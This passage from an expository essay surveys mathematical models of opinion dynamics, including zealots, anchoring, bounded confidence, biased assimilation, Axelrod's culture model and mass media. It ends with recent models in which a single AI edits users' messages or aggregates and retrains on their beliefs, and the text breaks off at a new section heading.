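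In a society like this, people keep changing their views, but the overall distribution of views is stable. The starting opinions of ordinary people have no lasting effect on that distribution. This picture probably fits opinions on current issues better than values, since few people swing back and forth between opposite moral outlooks. One of the real cases Acemoglu and colleagues had in mind was large short-term swings in how people vote.

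### Zealots among people who copy

In the voter model, people move all the way to the view of whoever they meet. Everyone holds one of two opinions, and at random moments somebody copies a random neighbour. A finite population that behaves like this always ends in consensus. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, each opinion's chance of becoming the consensus equals its starting share.

Stubborn agents in the voter model are usually called zealots, although Starnini and colleagues point out that the word used to mean something milder. In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, Mobilia (2003) used it for a person whose neighbours can talk him out of his opinion but who keeps going back to it. Mobilia put one such zealot in an endless grid of people. On a line or a flat grid, the zealot eventually wins everyone over, though on a flat grid this is extremely slow.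 The opposition that remains after a thousand rounds takes about a million rounds to halve. On a grid with three or more dimensions, the zealot's influence fades with distance and hardly affects people far away.

The explanation comes from tracing an opinion back from the person who holds it to the person she copied, then to the person he copied, and so on. This path is a random walk. On an infinite line or flat grid, the walk is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but on an infinite three-dimensional grid it may never do so. In a finite population the walk always reaches the zealot, so everyone eventually adopts the zealot's opinion, but on a three-dimensional grid the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of people. A zealot who influences only a few neighbours is therefore much weaker than a newspaper that everyone reads.

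If each side has some zealots, people who never change their minds, the population never reaches consensus. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) studies this in a population where anyone can copy anyone. With one zealot on each side, every split of opinion is equally likely in the long run. With 100 on each side, the paper's formula implies that support for either opinion is within about 3.5 percentage points of half about two-thirds of the time, whether the population is a hundred thousand or a billion. If the sides have unequal numbers of zealots, average support for an opinion matches its share of the zealots, so 135 against 45 gives the larger side 75% on average, whatever everyone else thought at the start.

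Population size does affect how long this takes. According to the same analysis, 200 zealots in a population of a million would take about 3,500 rounds to bring opinion halfway to its long-run balance, with everyone updating once per round on average. By then, the zealots themselves would surely have changed. Mobilia and colleagues compare the model's fluctuations with US presidential elections, in which the winner's share has ranged from about 48% to 61%. The resemblance is only qualitative, and many other processes could keep elections within that range.

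If people copy only their neighbours, the zealots' positions in the network also matter. On a ring, everyone between two zealots with the same opinion eventually adopts that opinion and keeps it, but between two opposed zealots, the border between the camps never stops moving. Yildiz and colleagues (2013) studied where to place zealots in a network to shift the average opinion as much as possible.

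### What anchors values, and what happens if the anchors drift

In Friedkin and Johnsen's account, people's starting views come from conditions outside the conversation, such as the characteristics of each person and of the group, and those conditions keep influencing them while they talk. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) calls the views that anchor people "prejudices" and attributes them to the group's history.

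The anchor for an opinion may well be a value. Ana might want cars on her street because she values independence, and return to that view however many traffic studies her neighbours show her. Temperament, upbringing, religious practice, economic interest or law might anchor the value itself, though this is harder to say. People's core values are linked to the conditions of their youth, which fits the idea that something formed early keeps influencing them. But none of these anchors is perfectly fixed. The Mormon Church, for example, reversed its position on plural marriage.

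*Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) argues for models in which people become more stubborn over time. This growing stubbornness can be enough to preserve a disagreement, even without any anchors. Suppose two people start by giving each other's opinion a weight of one-quarter, and both halve that weight every round. The gap between them never shrinks below about 29% of its original size.

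The model can also be read as one in which nobody's values change. *Countering Election Sway* treats the anchor as a person's private opinion and the changing number as the opinion they express under peer pressure. If that is right, people who move towards their neighbours are only conforming in public, and they might vote quite differently in a secret ballot.

Friedkin and Johnsen's general equation lets outside conditions change over time, but they solved it only for constant conditions. If those changes move people's anchors, their opinions follow. Everyone's final opinion is a weighted average of anchors, so if every anchor rises by 0.1, every opinion eventually rises by 0.1 too. Changing anchors can also take a population outside the range of views it started with, which neither averaging nor fixed anchors can do. In a society where nobody objected to slavery, the first objection would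 have to start with a changed anchor, for example because a new experience changed someone's view before she had talked to anyone.

Anchors might also slowly shift towards the opinions around them. Children, for example, form their first views partly from what adults say. Suppose that, in the population with an anchoring of 0.1 and a weight of 0.01 on an unmoving source, each person's anchor moves 1% of the way towards their current opinion every round. Opinions quickly move nearly 9% of the way to the source and then appear to stop. But as the anchors shift, the remaining gap halves about every 800 rounds, so it closes over centuries or millennia, depending on how long a round is. Without a source, the differences between people in a connected population also fade until everyone agrees. Anchors therefore preserve disagreement permanently only if something other than social influence keeps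 renewing them.

The source may drift too. When Abrahamsson and colleagues replaced their stubborn agent with one whose view drifts, the population still herded behind it.

A population can reliably return to a state that its members would not choose. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe an interpretation of the Friedkin-Johnsen model in which each person dislikes both disagreeing with others and departing from her own starting view. Opinions settle where nobody can reduce her own discomfort by moving alone, but the group's total discomfort is generally higher than it could be. Everyone might be better off if they all moved a little closer together, yet each would then have a reason to move back.

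Fixed anchors can keep people apart, but in the Friedkin-Johnsen model no one ends up outside the range of the anchors. In the example with two types, talking always narrows the gap or leaves it unchanged. So if conversation sometimes drives groups further apart than they started, neither stubbornness nor anchoring explains it.

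## When people listen selectively: separate camps, opposed camps and random change

In the models so far, people keep listening to the same contacts however much they disagree. Real people often stop listening to someone whose views seem absurd or wicked. Bounded-confidence models account for this by adding a confidence bound, the largest difference of opinion at which one person still listens to another. A population can then split into lasting camps even without stubborn agents or anchors.

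### Listening only to people with similar views

Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, asked when a group ends in consensus, polarization or fragmentation. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, each person moves to the plain average of all opinions within a set distance of her own, including her own. Everyone updates at the same time, then repeats the step with the new opinions. This is still averaging, but the influence weights now depend on how far apart people's opinions are.

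Suppose five people start at 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and the bound is 0.30. The lowest two hear only each other and meet at 0.05, and the highest two meet at 0.95. The person at 0.5 is 0.4 away from her nearest neighbours, so she hears nobody and doesn't move. These three camps form after one round and never change.

With a bound of 0.42, the same people reach consensus in four rounds:

| Round | Started at 0 | Started at 0.1 | Started at 0.5 | Started at 0.9 | Started at 1 |
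|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.5 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The people who started at 0.1 and 0.9 can now hear the one in the middle, and they pull their more extreme neighbours towards it. After three rounds the two sides are 0.417 apart, just within the bound, so everyone can hear everyone else. The change from camps to consensus is abrupt. These people end in three camps with a bound of 0.39 and in one with a bound of 0.40.

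The Hegselmann-Krause model always settles after a finite number of rounds, with its final camps further apart than the bound, according to results cited in *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026). If a very large population starts with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, a single camp forms when the bound is about 0.19 or higher, according to *The noisy Hegselmann-Krause model for opinion dynamics* (Pineda, Toral and Hernández-García, 2013).

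In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, people meet in random pairs. If two people's opinions, x and x′, differ by less than the bound, the first moves to x + μ(x′ − x) and the second to x′ + μ(x − x′). Otherwise neither opinion changes. The number μ sets how far the opinions move, and at its maximum of 0.5 both move to the midpoint.

Chance now affects the outcome. With a bound of 0.42 and μ at 0.5, the same five people can form two or three camps, depending on who meets first. If the lowest two meet each other first, and so do the highest two, the person in the middle is left more than 0.42 from everyone else, and there are three camps. But if the person at 0.1 first meets the person at 0.5, both move to 0.3. The person at 0 can then join them, and those three settle at 0.2 while the other two settle at 0.95.

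*Noisy continuous-opinion dynamics* (Pineda, Toral and Hernández-García, 2009) describes this model's outcomes for a very large population whose opinions start evenly spread. With a bound of 0.5 or more, everyone agrees. Below that, nearly everyone still joins one central camp, but groups of about 1% of the population or less remain near the two ends. The central camp splits in two when the bound falls to about 0.27, and a third large camp forms between those two at about 0.18. *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann* reports that the threshold of 0.5 for complete consensus is the same whatever network connects people.

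As a rough rule, the number of camps in the Deffuant-Weisbuch model is 1/(2 × bound), rounded down, so a bound of 0.1 gives about five. Each camp draws in people from up to one bound away on either side, so it covers about two bounds of the scale. *Persuasion dynamics* notes that the rule counts only large camps, not the few people left between them.

### How more openness can prevent agreement

In the Hegselmann-Krause model, people who listen more widely can end up further apart. Suppose five people start at 0, five at 1, and one each at 0.25, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.75. If everyone listens to opinions within 0.44 of their own, they reach consensus in six rounds. If they listen to opinions within 0.48, they end in two camps, at about 0.13 and 0.87.

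The outcome depends on the people at 0.45 and 0.55. With the narrower bound, they can't hear the crowds at the ends, so they meet at 0.5 and stay there, and both crowds gradually move towards them. With the wider bound, each of them hears the nearer crowd but not the farther one. In the first round they move to 0.22 and 0.78, which leaves nobody in the middle to connect the two sides. With a still wider bound of 0.55, they would hear both crowds, and the group would agree again.

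Small populations are also unpredictable. At a bound of 0.28, the Deffuant-Weisbuch model predicts a single large camp for an infinite population, but almost half of the simulations that Pineda and colleagues ran with 1,000 people ended in two. Rounding errors can matter too. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.8 minus 0.7 comes out slightly above 0.1, so a program with a bound of 0.1 would wrongly stop people with those two opinions from influencing each other. *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (Hegselmann, 2023) corrects errors and omissions in the 2002 analysis and concludes that the model used there must be computed with exact fractions.

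We therefore can't use these thresholds to infer how tolerant a real society must be to reach agreement about values. They assume evenly spread opinions and the same bound for everyone. If some people are extremists with very narrow bounds, opinions in the Deffuant-Weisbuch model can fluctuate for ever, much as they do between opposed stubborn agents, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018). But the models show that camps can form even when people compromise with everyone they listen to, and that the number of camps can depend on a population's history.

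### Hostile ties

Like other kinds of averaging, selective listening can't push anyone beyond the group's initial range of opinions. Whole groups can end up further apart than they began only if something drives them away from each other.

One possibility is that some people dislike each other. In a model Claudio Altafini proposed in 2013, ties between people can be friendly or hostile. *Dieu khien he da tac tu* (2026), a Vietnamese textbook on systems of many interacting agents, describes the network as a signed graph, in which friendly ties have positive weights and hostile ties have negative ones. Opinions range from −1 (strongly against) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (strongly in favour). People move towards their friends' opinions and the opposite of their enemies' opinions.

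Two lasting camps form if the network has structural balance, meaning it divides into two groups with only friendly ties inside each and only hostile ties between them. If the network is also connected, everyone in one group ends at the same opinion and everyone in the other at its exact opposite, unless the starting opinions cancel out. If the network isn't balanced, everyone ends at 0.

Suppose Ana and Ben are friends, and both dislike Cara, who dislikes them back. Each person repeatedly updates their opinion, giving a weight of one-half to their own opinion and one-quarter to each of the others, with a minus sign for an enemy. They start at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so all three are mildly in favour. Ana and Ben end at 0.13 and Cara at −0.13. Cara has changed sides only because people she dislikes shared her view, and the largest gap in the group has grown from 0.2 to 0.27. If we recorded Cara's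 opinion with its sign reversed, all the ties would become friendly and this would be ordinary averaging, which is why all three end equally far from zero.

If Ben makes peace with Cara but Ana doesn't, Ben's two friends are enemies, so the network is no longer balanced and all three drift to 0. They become neutral because the pressures on them cancel out, not because they compromise. A society with complicated enmities seems unlikely to become indifferent to slavery or religion for this reason. The model also depends on people moving away from the views of those they dislike, but *Individualization as Driving Force of Clustering Phenomena in Humans* (Mäs, Flache and Helbing, 2010) found little support for this in recent experiments.

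### Biased reading of evidence

People can also move apart without disliking each other if they accept evidence that supports their views and look for faults in the rest. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. In a 1979 study, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed people with opposing views the same mixed evidence, and both sides became more extreme.

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, added this to the averaging model. An opinion x between 0 and 1 is a person's degree of support for one of two positions, and s is the average opinion of the people around her. If she puts no direct weight on her own current opinion, her next opinion is

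x^b s / [x^b s + (1 − x)^b (1 − s)].

The number b measures her bias. She multiplies the support she hears for each position by her own support for it raised to the power b. If b is 0, this factor equals 1 and she adopts the average, s. Suppose her opinion is 0.8 and the people around her are evenly divided, so s is 0.5. With b at 0.5 she moves to 0.67, with b at 1 she stays at 0.8, and with b at 2 she moves to 0.94.

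Dandekar and colleagues then consider two groups of equal size that start equally far on either side of the middle. Everyone has the same bias and most of their contacts are in their own group. There are three possible outcomes:

- If b is at least 1, the groups move to opposite extremes, 0 and 1, even if they started close together and mix a great deal.
- If b is below 1 but at least twice the share of contacts who belong to the other group, the groups settle at two different opinions.
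- If b is lower than that, they agree on 0.5.

When b is 0.5, for example, the groups reach consensus if 60% of people's contacts are in their own group. If 90% are, the groups settle at about 0.98 and 0.02, wherever they started, so the second outcome can be almost as divided as the first.

In Dandekar and colleagues' model, even extreme homophily polarizes people only in combination with bias. They proved that without bias, if influence between people is mutual, a round of ordinary averaging never increases total disagreement across the network's ties, even if the network includes zealots. They measure total disagreement by squaring the difference across each tie, weighting it by the tie's strength and adding up the results.

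Biased assimilation also changes the effect of a source whose position never changes. In the averaging model, a newspaper fixed at 0.7 eventually brings everyone to 0.7. If readers have a bias of 2, those who start above 0.3 move to 1 and those below it move to 0, so hardly anyone ends up agreeing with the newspaper. A balanced newspaper, fixed at 0.5, sends readers who start at 0.4 and 0.6 to opposite extremes.

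It isn't clear how far this applies to values, because Lord and colleagues studied how people read research findings. Dandekar and colleagues suggest experiments to measure how strong bias and homophily must be for people to polarize. Without such measurements, we can't know which of their three outcomes to expect.

### How differences survive in Axelrod's model

All of these models put opinions on a line, where people can always meet partway, but many values don't seem to work like that. In 1997, the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a model of culture in which people either adopt a neighbour's trait or keep their own. He wanted to know why cultural differences persist if people become more alike whenever they interact.

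Each person has a fixed number of features, such as religion, political orientation and favourite sport, and each feature can take one of several traits. People live on a grid and begin with random traits. At each step, the model picks two neighbours. The probability that they interact equals the share of features on which they agree. If they interact, one copies the other's trait on a feature where they differ.

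Suppose two neighbours agree on two of ten features. When the model picks them, they have a 20% chance of interacting. If they interact, they then agree on three features, and the chance rises to 30% next time. Each interaction makes them more alike and so more likely to interact again, which is why neighbours who have anything in common tend to become identical. Neighbours who have nothing in common don't interact, so the population stops changing when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different.

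Whether one culture or many remain depends mainly on how many traits each feature can take. In *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci put the threshold at about 54 traits when there are ten features. Below that, one culture spreads across the whole grid, and above it, many survive. With 10 traits per feature, two random people have nothing in common 35% of the time, so most pairs can influence each other. With 55 traits, that figure rises to 83%.

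Different cultures can survive side by side without hostility, stubbornness or geographic isolation, because neighbours who have no traits in common don't interact. But Axelrod's rule treats all features alike, so sharing a sport makes someone as likely to adopt a neighbour's religion as sharing a language would. Like averaging, the model also can't explain where new moral ideas come from, unless traits sometimes change at random.

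### Small random changes can merge camps

In these models, one person's change of mind can merge two camps. In the first example, the person at 0.5 could stay there for ever. But if a book moved her to 0.3, she would come within range of the two people at 0.05, and all three would settle at 0.13. People often change their minds for private reasons, so we need to know whether camps can survive such changes.

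In the Hegselmann-Krause model, small enough random changes always bring the camps together eventually. In *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, Su, Chen and Hong (2015) gave each person an independent random push every round, with an average of zero. They proved that if no push is larger than half the bound, everyone eventually comes within one bound of everyone else and stays there. The camps merge because a long enough run of pushes will sooner or later happen to move them together. Once everyone listens to everyone else, they all move to the same average, and pushes of at most half the bound can't separate any two people by more than one bound. If larger pushes can occur in both directions, the group can't stay together permanently.

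The proof gives little information about how long merging takes, which could be an enormous time in a large population. In a simulation by Su and colleagues with 20 people and a bound of 0.2, three camps did merge when the pushes were at most 0.02. Even after merging, the shared opinion keeps wandering over the whole scale and reaches both ends again and again. With pushes spread evenly up to 0.02, it takes roughly 40,000 rounds to drift half the length of the scale in a group of 20, but about two billion in a group of a million, because independent pushes mostly cancel out. A war or a new technology that pushes everyone in the same direction could move a large society much faster.

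The effect of random change depends on its kind as well as its size. In simulations with 1,000 people, Pineda and colleagues found that when people occasionally make small jumps from their current opinion, the camps drift and merge until one remains. If people can jump anywhere on the scale, the camps need not merge. At a bound of 0.242, with a 2% chance of a jump at each update, the population kept switching between one large camp and two. When the chance of a jump exceeded about 51%, the camps dissolved and opinions spread over the scale.

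Jumps across the whole scale can represent people dying and newcomers with unrelated views replacing them. They can also represent something like anchoring. Pineda and colleagues (2009) point out that the same rule describes people who sometimes return to a preferred opinion of their own, if those opinions are randomly spread over the scale. So gradual changes of mind tend to break up camps, but a supply of people with very different starting points can keep a population divided.

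Axelrod's cultures are fragile for a similar reason. Two neighbours with nothing in common can begin to influence each other if one happens to pick up a trait the other has. In *Global culture*, Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues repeatedly changed one random trait of one person and let the population settle again. This eventually produced a single culture on grids where many would otherwise have survived.

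When random changes happen continually, the result depends on how often they happen and on population size. In a population of N people, a change takes about N ln N steps to spread or die out, where ln is the natural logarithm. If changes are usually further apart than that, one culture dominates, though over long periods another replaces it. If they are closer together, new differences appear before old ones disappear, and many cultures coexist.

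In a population of 2,500, one culture comes to dominate only if random changes are rarer than roughly one in the whole population every eight rounds, where a round has as many steps as there are people. For a million people, the threshold is one every fourteen rounds, so each person would have to change at random less than once in about 14 million rounds. By this estimate, any realistic large society would stay diverse. Klemm and colleagues found almost the same pattern when people copied neighbours regardless of how much they had in common. Axelrod's rule that similar people influence each other more easily therefore does little to explain diversity once there are random changes.

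### When people want to be different

Constant randomness does not easily produce the pattern that seems most common in real societies, where people agree within groups and disagree between them. In simulations by Mäs and colleagues, weak randomness in a bounded-confidence model merged everyone into one camp, and stronger randomness produced one large camp surrounded by scattered individuals. A small chance of listening to someone outside the bound also led to a single camp.

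Mäs and colleagues proposed a model in which everyone influences everyone else, but people with similar opinions influence each other most. Each person's opinion also changes randomly, and these changes are larger when more people hold a similar opinion. The researchers give the example of fashion, where people copy a new style from others they like until it becomes so common that some start dressing differently.

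The simulations, with 100 people, produced three patterns. When the wish to be different was weak, everyone stayed in one group, whose average opinion drifted. When it was very strong, opinions scattered over the whole scale. In between, several camps formed and lasted, even if everyone had started with the same opinion. Small camps sometimes drifted together and merged, but the members of a large merged camp became more eager to differ, so it split again. The number of camps stayed roughly stable.

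This is one of the few models here in which fragmentation recovers after a disturbance. Whether it applies to values depends on whether people want their values to be unusual. Someone may stop wearing a jacket because everybody has one, but she probably won't give up honesty because her neighbours are honest. The wish to be distinctive seems more likely to affect values that groups use to define themselves, such as those of a religious movement or a subculture.

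### When a strong broadcast increases diversity

In Axelrod's model, sending everyone the same message can make people less alike. Shibanai and co-authors reported this in 2001 after adding a virtual neighbour that everyone shared and that held the most common trait for each feature. Rather like an AI aggregator, this neighbour only repeated what most of the population already thought.

In the version by González-Avella and colleagues, the broadcast's traits stay fixed whatever the population does. Each time a person has a chance to change, she pays attention to either the broadcast or a neighbour. The probability that she pays attention to the broadcast is called its strength. The chance that the broadcast then influences her equals the share of features on which she already agrees with it, and the same rule applies to a neighbour.

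The model had 2,500 people, each with ten features and 35 possible traits for each feature. Without a broadcast, everyone ended up with the same culture, which could be any of the possible ones. With a weak broadcast, everyone adopted the broadcast's culture. Above a strength of about 0.05, many cultures survived, and stronger broadcasts left more of them.

The main reason is that a broadcast can't influence people who have nothing in common with it. *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained* (Peres and Fontanari, 2011) considers what happens if people listen only to the broadcast. Anyone who starts with at least one of the broadcast's traits eventually copies the rest, and everyone else stays the same. With F features and q possible traits for each, the share of people the broadcast can never influence is (1 − 1/q)^F. This is 33% for five features with five traits each, and 75% for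 the ten features with 35 traits each in the earlier study.

Neighbours reduce this share, because someone who has nothing in common with the broadcast may pick up one of its traits from a neighbour, and the broadcast can then influence them directly. A weak broadcast wins over more people than a strong one because it leaves more time for neighbours to influence each other. González-Avella and colleagues add that a strong broadcast quickly converts the people it can reach, who then have less in common with the remaining people around them.

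"Diversity" here can also mean that nearly everyone shares one culture while many tiny ones survive. In Peres and Fontanari's simulations with five features and five traits, the largest camp always shared the broadcast's culture and was larger than all the others combined. In large populations, the other camps averaged about three people each. Peres and Fontanari's earlier paper, *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model* (2009), showed that even a very weak broadcast prevents complete uniformity if the population is large enough. But the curve they later fitted to their results puts only about 0.2% of people outside the largest camp at a broadcast strength of 0.05, and about one in a million at 0.01.

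The result doesn't depend on who controls the message. *Local versus global interactions in nonequilibrium transitions* reports similar effects from a broadcast with fixed content and from media that reflect the prevailing culture, though media that reflected local culture were more effective at making people alike than a single global broadcast. It requires, however, that some people have nothing in common with the broadcast. Rodríguez and Moreno (2010), in *Effects of Mass Media action on the Axelrod Model with Social Influence*, studied a broadcast that always has something in common with everyone. Under Axelrod's original rule, such a broadcast would eventually convert the whole population, whatever its strength.

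Random changes would probably weaken the effect too, because a person the broadcast can't reach might acquire one of its traits by chance and then be influenced by it. If people listened to the broadcast however little they had in common with it, they would all end up adopting its traits, just as everyone in the averaging model ended up agreeing with the newspaper whose position never changed.

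## Models of one AI shared by everyone

In the earlier models, newspapers and broadcasts could influence people, but they never altered the messages people sent one another, and most were not influenced by their audience. An AI system can both alter people's messages and learn from its users. Three recent models each place a single AI in a population. In the first, the AI edits the messages people send. In the second, it combines people's beliefs into a summary and shows it to them. The third is similar, except that people keep gathering evidence and don't realise that the AI's answers already contain their own views.

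### An AI that edits every message

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, start from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, where everyone keeps some weight on her starting view. They add an AI that rewrites each message before anyone else reads it, as a button for polishing posts on a social media platform might. If the writer's opinion is x, her readers see

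m x + (1 − m) n.

The view the AI treats as neutral is n, and m now stands for the share of the writer's opinion that remains after the edit. The edit moves every message part of the way towards n, except a message already at n, which stays the same. If m is 0.9 and n is 1, a message at 0.5 reaches its readers as 0.55.

Everything else works as before. A person's next opinion is

a × her starting view + (1 − a) × the weighted average of the edited opinions she hears,

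where a is her anchoring. Since every edited opinion contains a little of n, this rule gives n a weight of (1 − a)(1 − m) in everyone's opinion, every round. A stubborn source works in exactly the same way, and Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. But people can decide not to read a newspaper, whereas the AI's view reaches them in their friends' words.

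The earlier formula for a stubborn source therefore applies. If everyone has the same anchoring and influence is balanced, the population's mean moves b/(a + b) of the way to n, where b = (1 − a)(1 − m). With a = 0.3 and m = 0.9, b is 0.07 and the mean moves about 19% of the way. If it starts at 0.5 and n is 1, it ends at about 0.595.

Editing everyone's starting views once would move the average message by only 0.05, which Tsirtsis and colleagues call the one-off bias. The lasting shift of 0.095 is nearly twice that. Readers absorb part of the first edit, write their next posts from their new opinions, and the AI then edits those too. In general, the lasting shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

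(1 − a) / (a + (1 − a)(1 − m)).

With m at 0.9, n at 1 and a starting mean of 0.5, this gives:

| Anchoring | Amplification factor | Lasting shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 |

In the last row, everyone ends at n. Without anchors, this happens no matter how light the edits are, though lighter edits make it slower. Light edits can matter even when people have anchors. If m is 0.99, the AI moves an average post by 0.005, which no reader would notice, but people with an anchoring of 0.01 would end up about halfway to n.

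*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes the same effect among language models that talk to each other. A small bias in each exchange adds up until it determines where the group ends up, and the starting opinions affect only how long that takes.

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that opinions have just one resting point. The proof is the same as for anchored people, except that each round now shrinks the difference between two copies of the population to at most m(1 − a) times its previous size, instead of 1 − a times. Editing therefore makes opinions settle sooner.

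The effect is most striking when nobody has an anchor. If people simply average one another's views, the population can settle anywhere, and an outside push shifts it permanently. Once the AI edits their messages, the population settles at n from any starting point and returns to n after any disturbance. The AI therefore makes the population's views much more stable by three of the four tests of a stable endpoint. But nobody in this population chose n, which matters for the fourth test, whether people would endorse the result if they knew how it came about.

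### Opinion can move while disagreement stays the same

An AI that pulls all messages towards one point does not necessarily bring people's views closer together. Suppose everyone listens equally to everyone, so they all hear the same average, and the AI shifts that average by the same amount for each of them. If anchoring (the weight people keep on their starting views) is 0.3, two people who start 0.5 apart end up 0.15 apart, with or without the AI. The AI does move the mean view from 0.5 to 0.595, but a poll that measured only disagreement would not detect this.

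The AI does reduce disagreement if people listen mainly to others of their own type. Take two types of equal size with an anchoring of 0.1. If 99% of people's contacts are of their own type, 85% of the original gap between the types remains without the AI, and about 48% remains with m at 0.9. If 90% of contacts are of the same type, the figures are 36% and 28%. Without the AI, the types stay apart because their members keep hearing their own views from each other, and the AI dilutes those views slightly each time.

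### Simulations on real networks

Real AI edits are less regular than the formula. Tsirtsis and colleagues had a language model improve human-written posts, measured how far the edits moved each opinion, and used the resulting curves in simulations on a Twitter network with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. Users started out leaning for or against a position, and a chosen share of them let the AI edit everything they posted.

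In one set of runs, about 60% of users leaned against abortion and the average anchoring was 0.3. Without the AI, average opinion stayed against abortion. The AI's edits leaned in favour of it, and average opinion became more favourable as more people used the AI. The shift was largest when users were almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. With 60% of users adopting the AI, the long-run shift reached up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That is the maximum over a range of settings, so it is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

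The proof of a single resting point covers only edits that follow the straight-line formula. With the measured curves, some users' opinions could keep changing even though the average settled. An AI that instead made every post more forceful in whichever direction it already leaned would have no single neutral point, and people without anchors might end at either extreme, depending on where they began.

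The weakest assumption is that everything influencing a person, apart from her anchor, comes through the AI. People's own current opinions also influence them, without passing through the AI. If these opinions get half of the weight that people don't give to their anchors, the lasting shift in the worked example falls from 0.095 to 0.052, and the amplification almost disappears. The basic model also leaves out writers who reject an edit because it isn't what they meant, and readers who learn to discount polished posts.

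### An AI retrained on the beliefs it shaped

The editor's neutral view never changes. Real AI systems get new versions, and developers train these partly on what people have written since the last one, including text that the last one influenced. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such a system to the basic averaging model, without anchors. Everyone starts with an equally good but imperfect estimate of some true value. The AI starts with no information. Its first output is a weighted average of people's starting beliefs, and after that

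AI's next output = k × its last output + (1 − k) × a weighted average of people's current beliefs,

a person's next belief = (1 − r) × the weighted average of the beliefs she hears + r × the AI's output.

The number r is how much people rely on the AI, and k is how much of its old output the AI keeps each round, so a low k means fast retraining. The weights in the AI's average reflect whose text it learns from.

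People still reach consensus. Mathematically, the AI is one more member of the population, linked to the others in both directions, so there is still only one closed group. Because the AI has no starting opinion of its own, the consensus is still a weighted average of people's starting beliefs, and the AI changes only how much each person's starting belief counts.

Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority, and people are ten times as likely to be linked to any given member of their own group as to a member of the other. Since everyone's information is equally good, the majority should have 67% of the weight. Without the AI it gets 78%. A majority member has 21 contacts for every 12 that a minority member has, simply because there are more people like her to know, and in this network influence goes with contacts. If r is 0.3 and k is 0.5, the formula from Acemoglu and colleagues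 gives:

| Share of the AI's training weight on the majority | Majority's weight in the consensus |
|---|---|
| 50% | 58% |
| 67% | 70% |
| 78% | 78% |
| 90% | 86% |

An AI that learns equally from every person would bring the majority close to its fair share. But if the majority writes nearly all the text, the AI makes the imbalance worse. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for groups of these relative sizes, the consensus is worse than with no AI whenever the majority's share of the training text is above 80%, and that the error grows as the groups become more segregated.

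An AI that deliberately favours the minority, giving it more than half the weight, helps at moderate levels of segregation if people rely on the AI only a little. In a well-mixed society it overcorrects, because there is little to correct. It also does harm in a very segregated society, because the two groups talk too little to correct the result.

### Why fast retraining is risky

The right training share depends on who uses the AI, which its designers may not know in advance. In the same two groups, with k still at 0.5, the majority might get almost all its beliefs from the AI while the minority ignores it. The AI then improves the consensus only if at least 70% of its training weight is on the majority. If only the minority uses it, that share has to be below 38%, so no single share works in both cases.

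With slower retraining, some training shares improve the consensus whatever mix of people uses the AI. When k is 0.95, any share between about 59% and 68% does so. For groups of this size and degree of segregation, such shares exist only when k is above about 0.9. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that there is also a threshold when designers don't know how segregated society is, below which essentially no training share is sure to improve the consensus.

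Their explanation is that a fast AI keeps learning from beliefs that it and the network have already distorted, while a slow one mostly repeats its first summary of views people had formed independently.

That advantage depends on the model's weakest assumption, that all the information arrives at the start. If people kept learning, a slow AI would hold them back by giving them an out-of-date summary. If the model is applied to values, a slow AI would keep returning people to the values they held when it was launched. This is close to aligning AI with present values, and it has the same drawback.

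Slow retraining protects best against unknown patterns of use, but it has a second drawback in that it makes a single act of tampering most damaging. If everyone relies on the AI equally, the AI's share of influence is r / (r + 1 − k). With r at 0.3, this share is 38% when k is 0.5 and 86% when k is 0.95. Tampering that shifts the AI's output once by 0.2 would therefore move everyone's final view by 0.075 when k is 0.5 and by 0.17 when k is 0.95. In the model, this change is permanent.

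### Several local AIs instead of one

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider two groups that each know only one of two topics first-hand. One group might know about local industry and the other about local hospitals. Each topic has a local AI that learns only from the group that knows the topic, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. They prove that such AIs improve the consensus on both topics compared with having no AI.

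The improvement can be large. In the example with k at 0.5, the informed group's weight without AI is 78% on the majority's topic but only 22% on the minority's. If each group gives a weight of 0.3 to the AI for its own topic and 0.1 to the other, the informed group's weight rises to 91% on the majority's topic and 63% on the minority's.

A single AI with one set of training weights can't match this. It divides influence between the groups the same way on every topic, so if the majority has 91% of the weight on its own topic, it also has 91% on the minority's topic, and the people who know about that topic have only 9%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove in general that replacing local AIs with one global AI makes the outcome worse on at least one topic.

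The comparison is slightly biased against the global AI. A real system could learn that doctors know more about hospitals and give them more weight on that topic, but the model requires the same weights on every topic. The model also gives people with no information a starting opinion of zero, so giving them any weight counts as an error.

### Counting the same evidence twice

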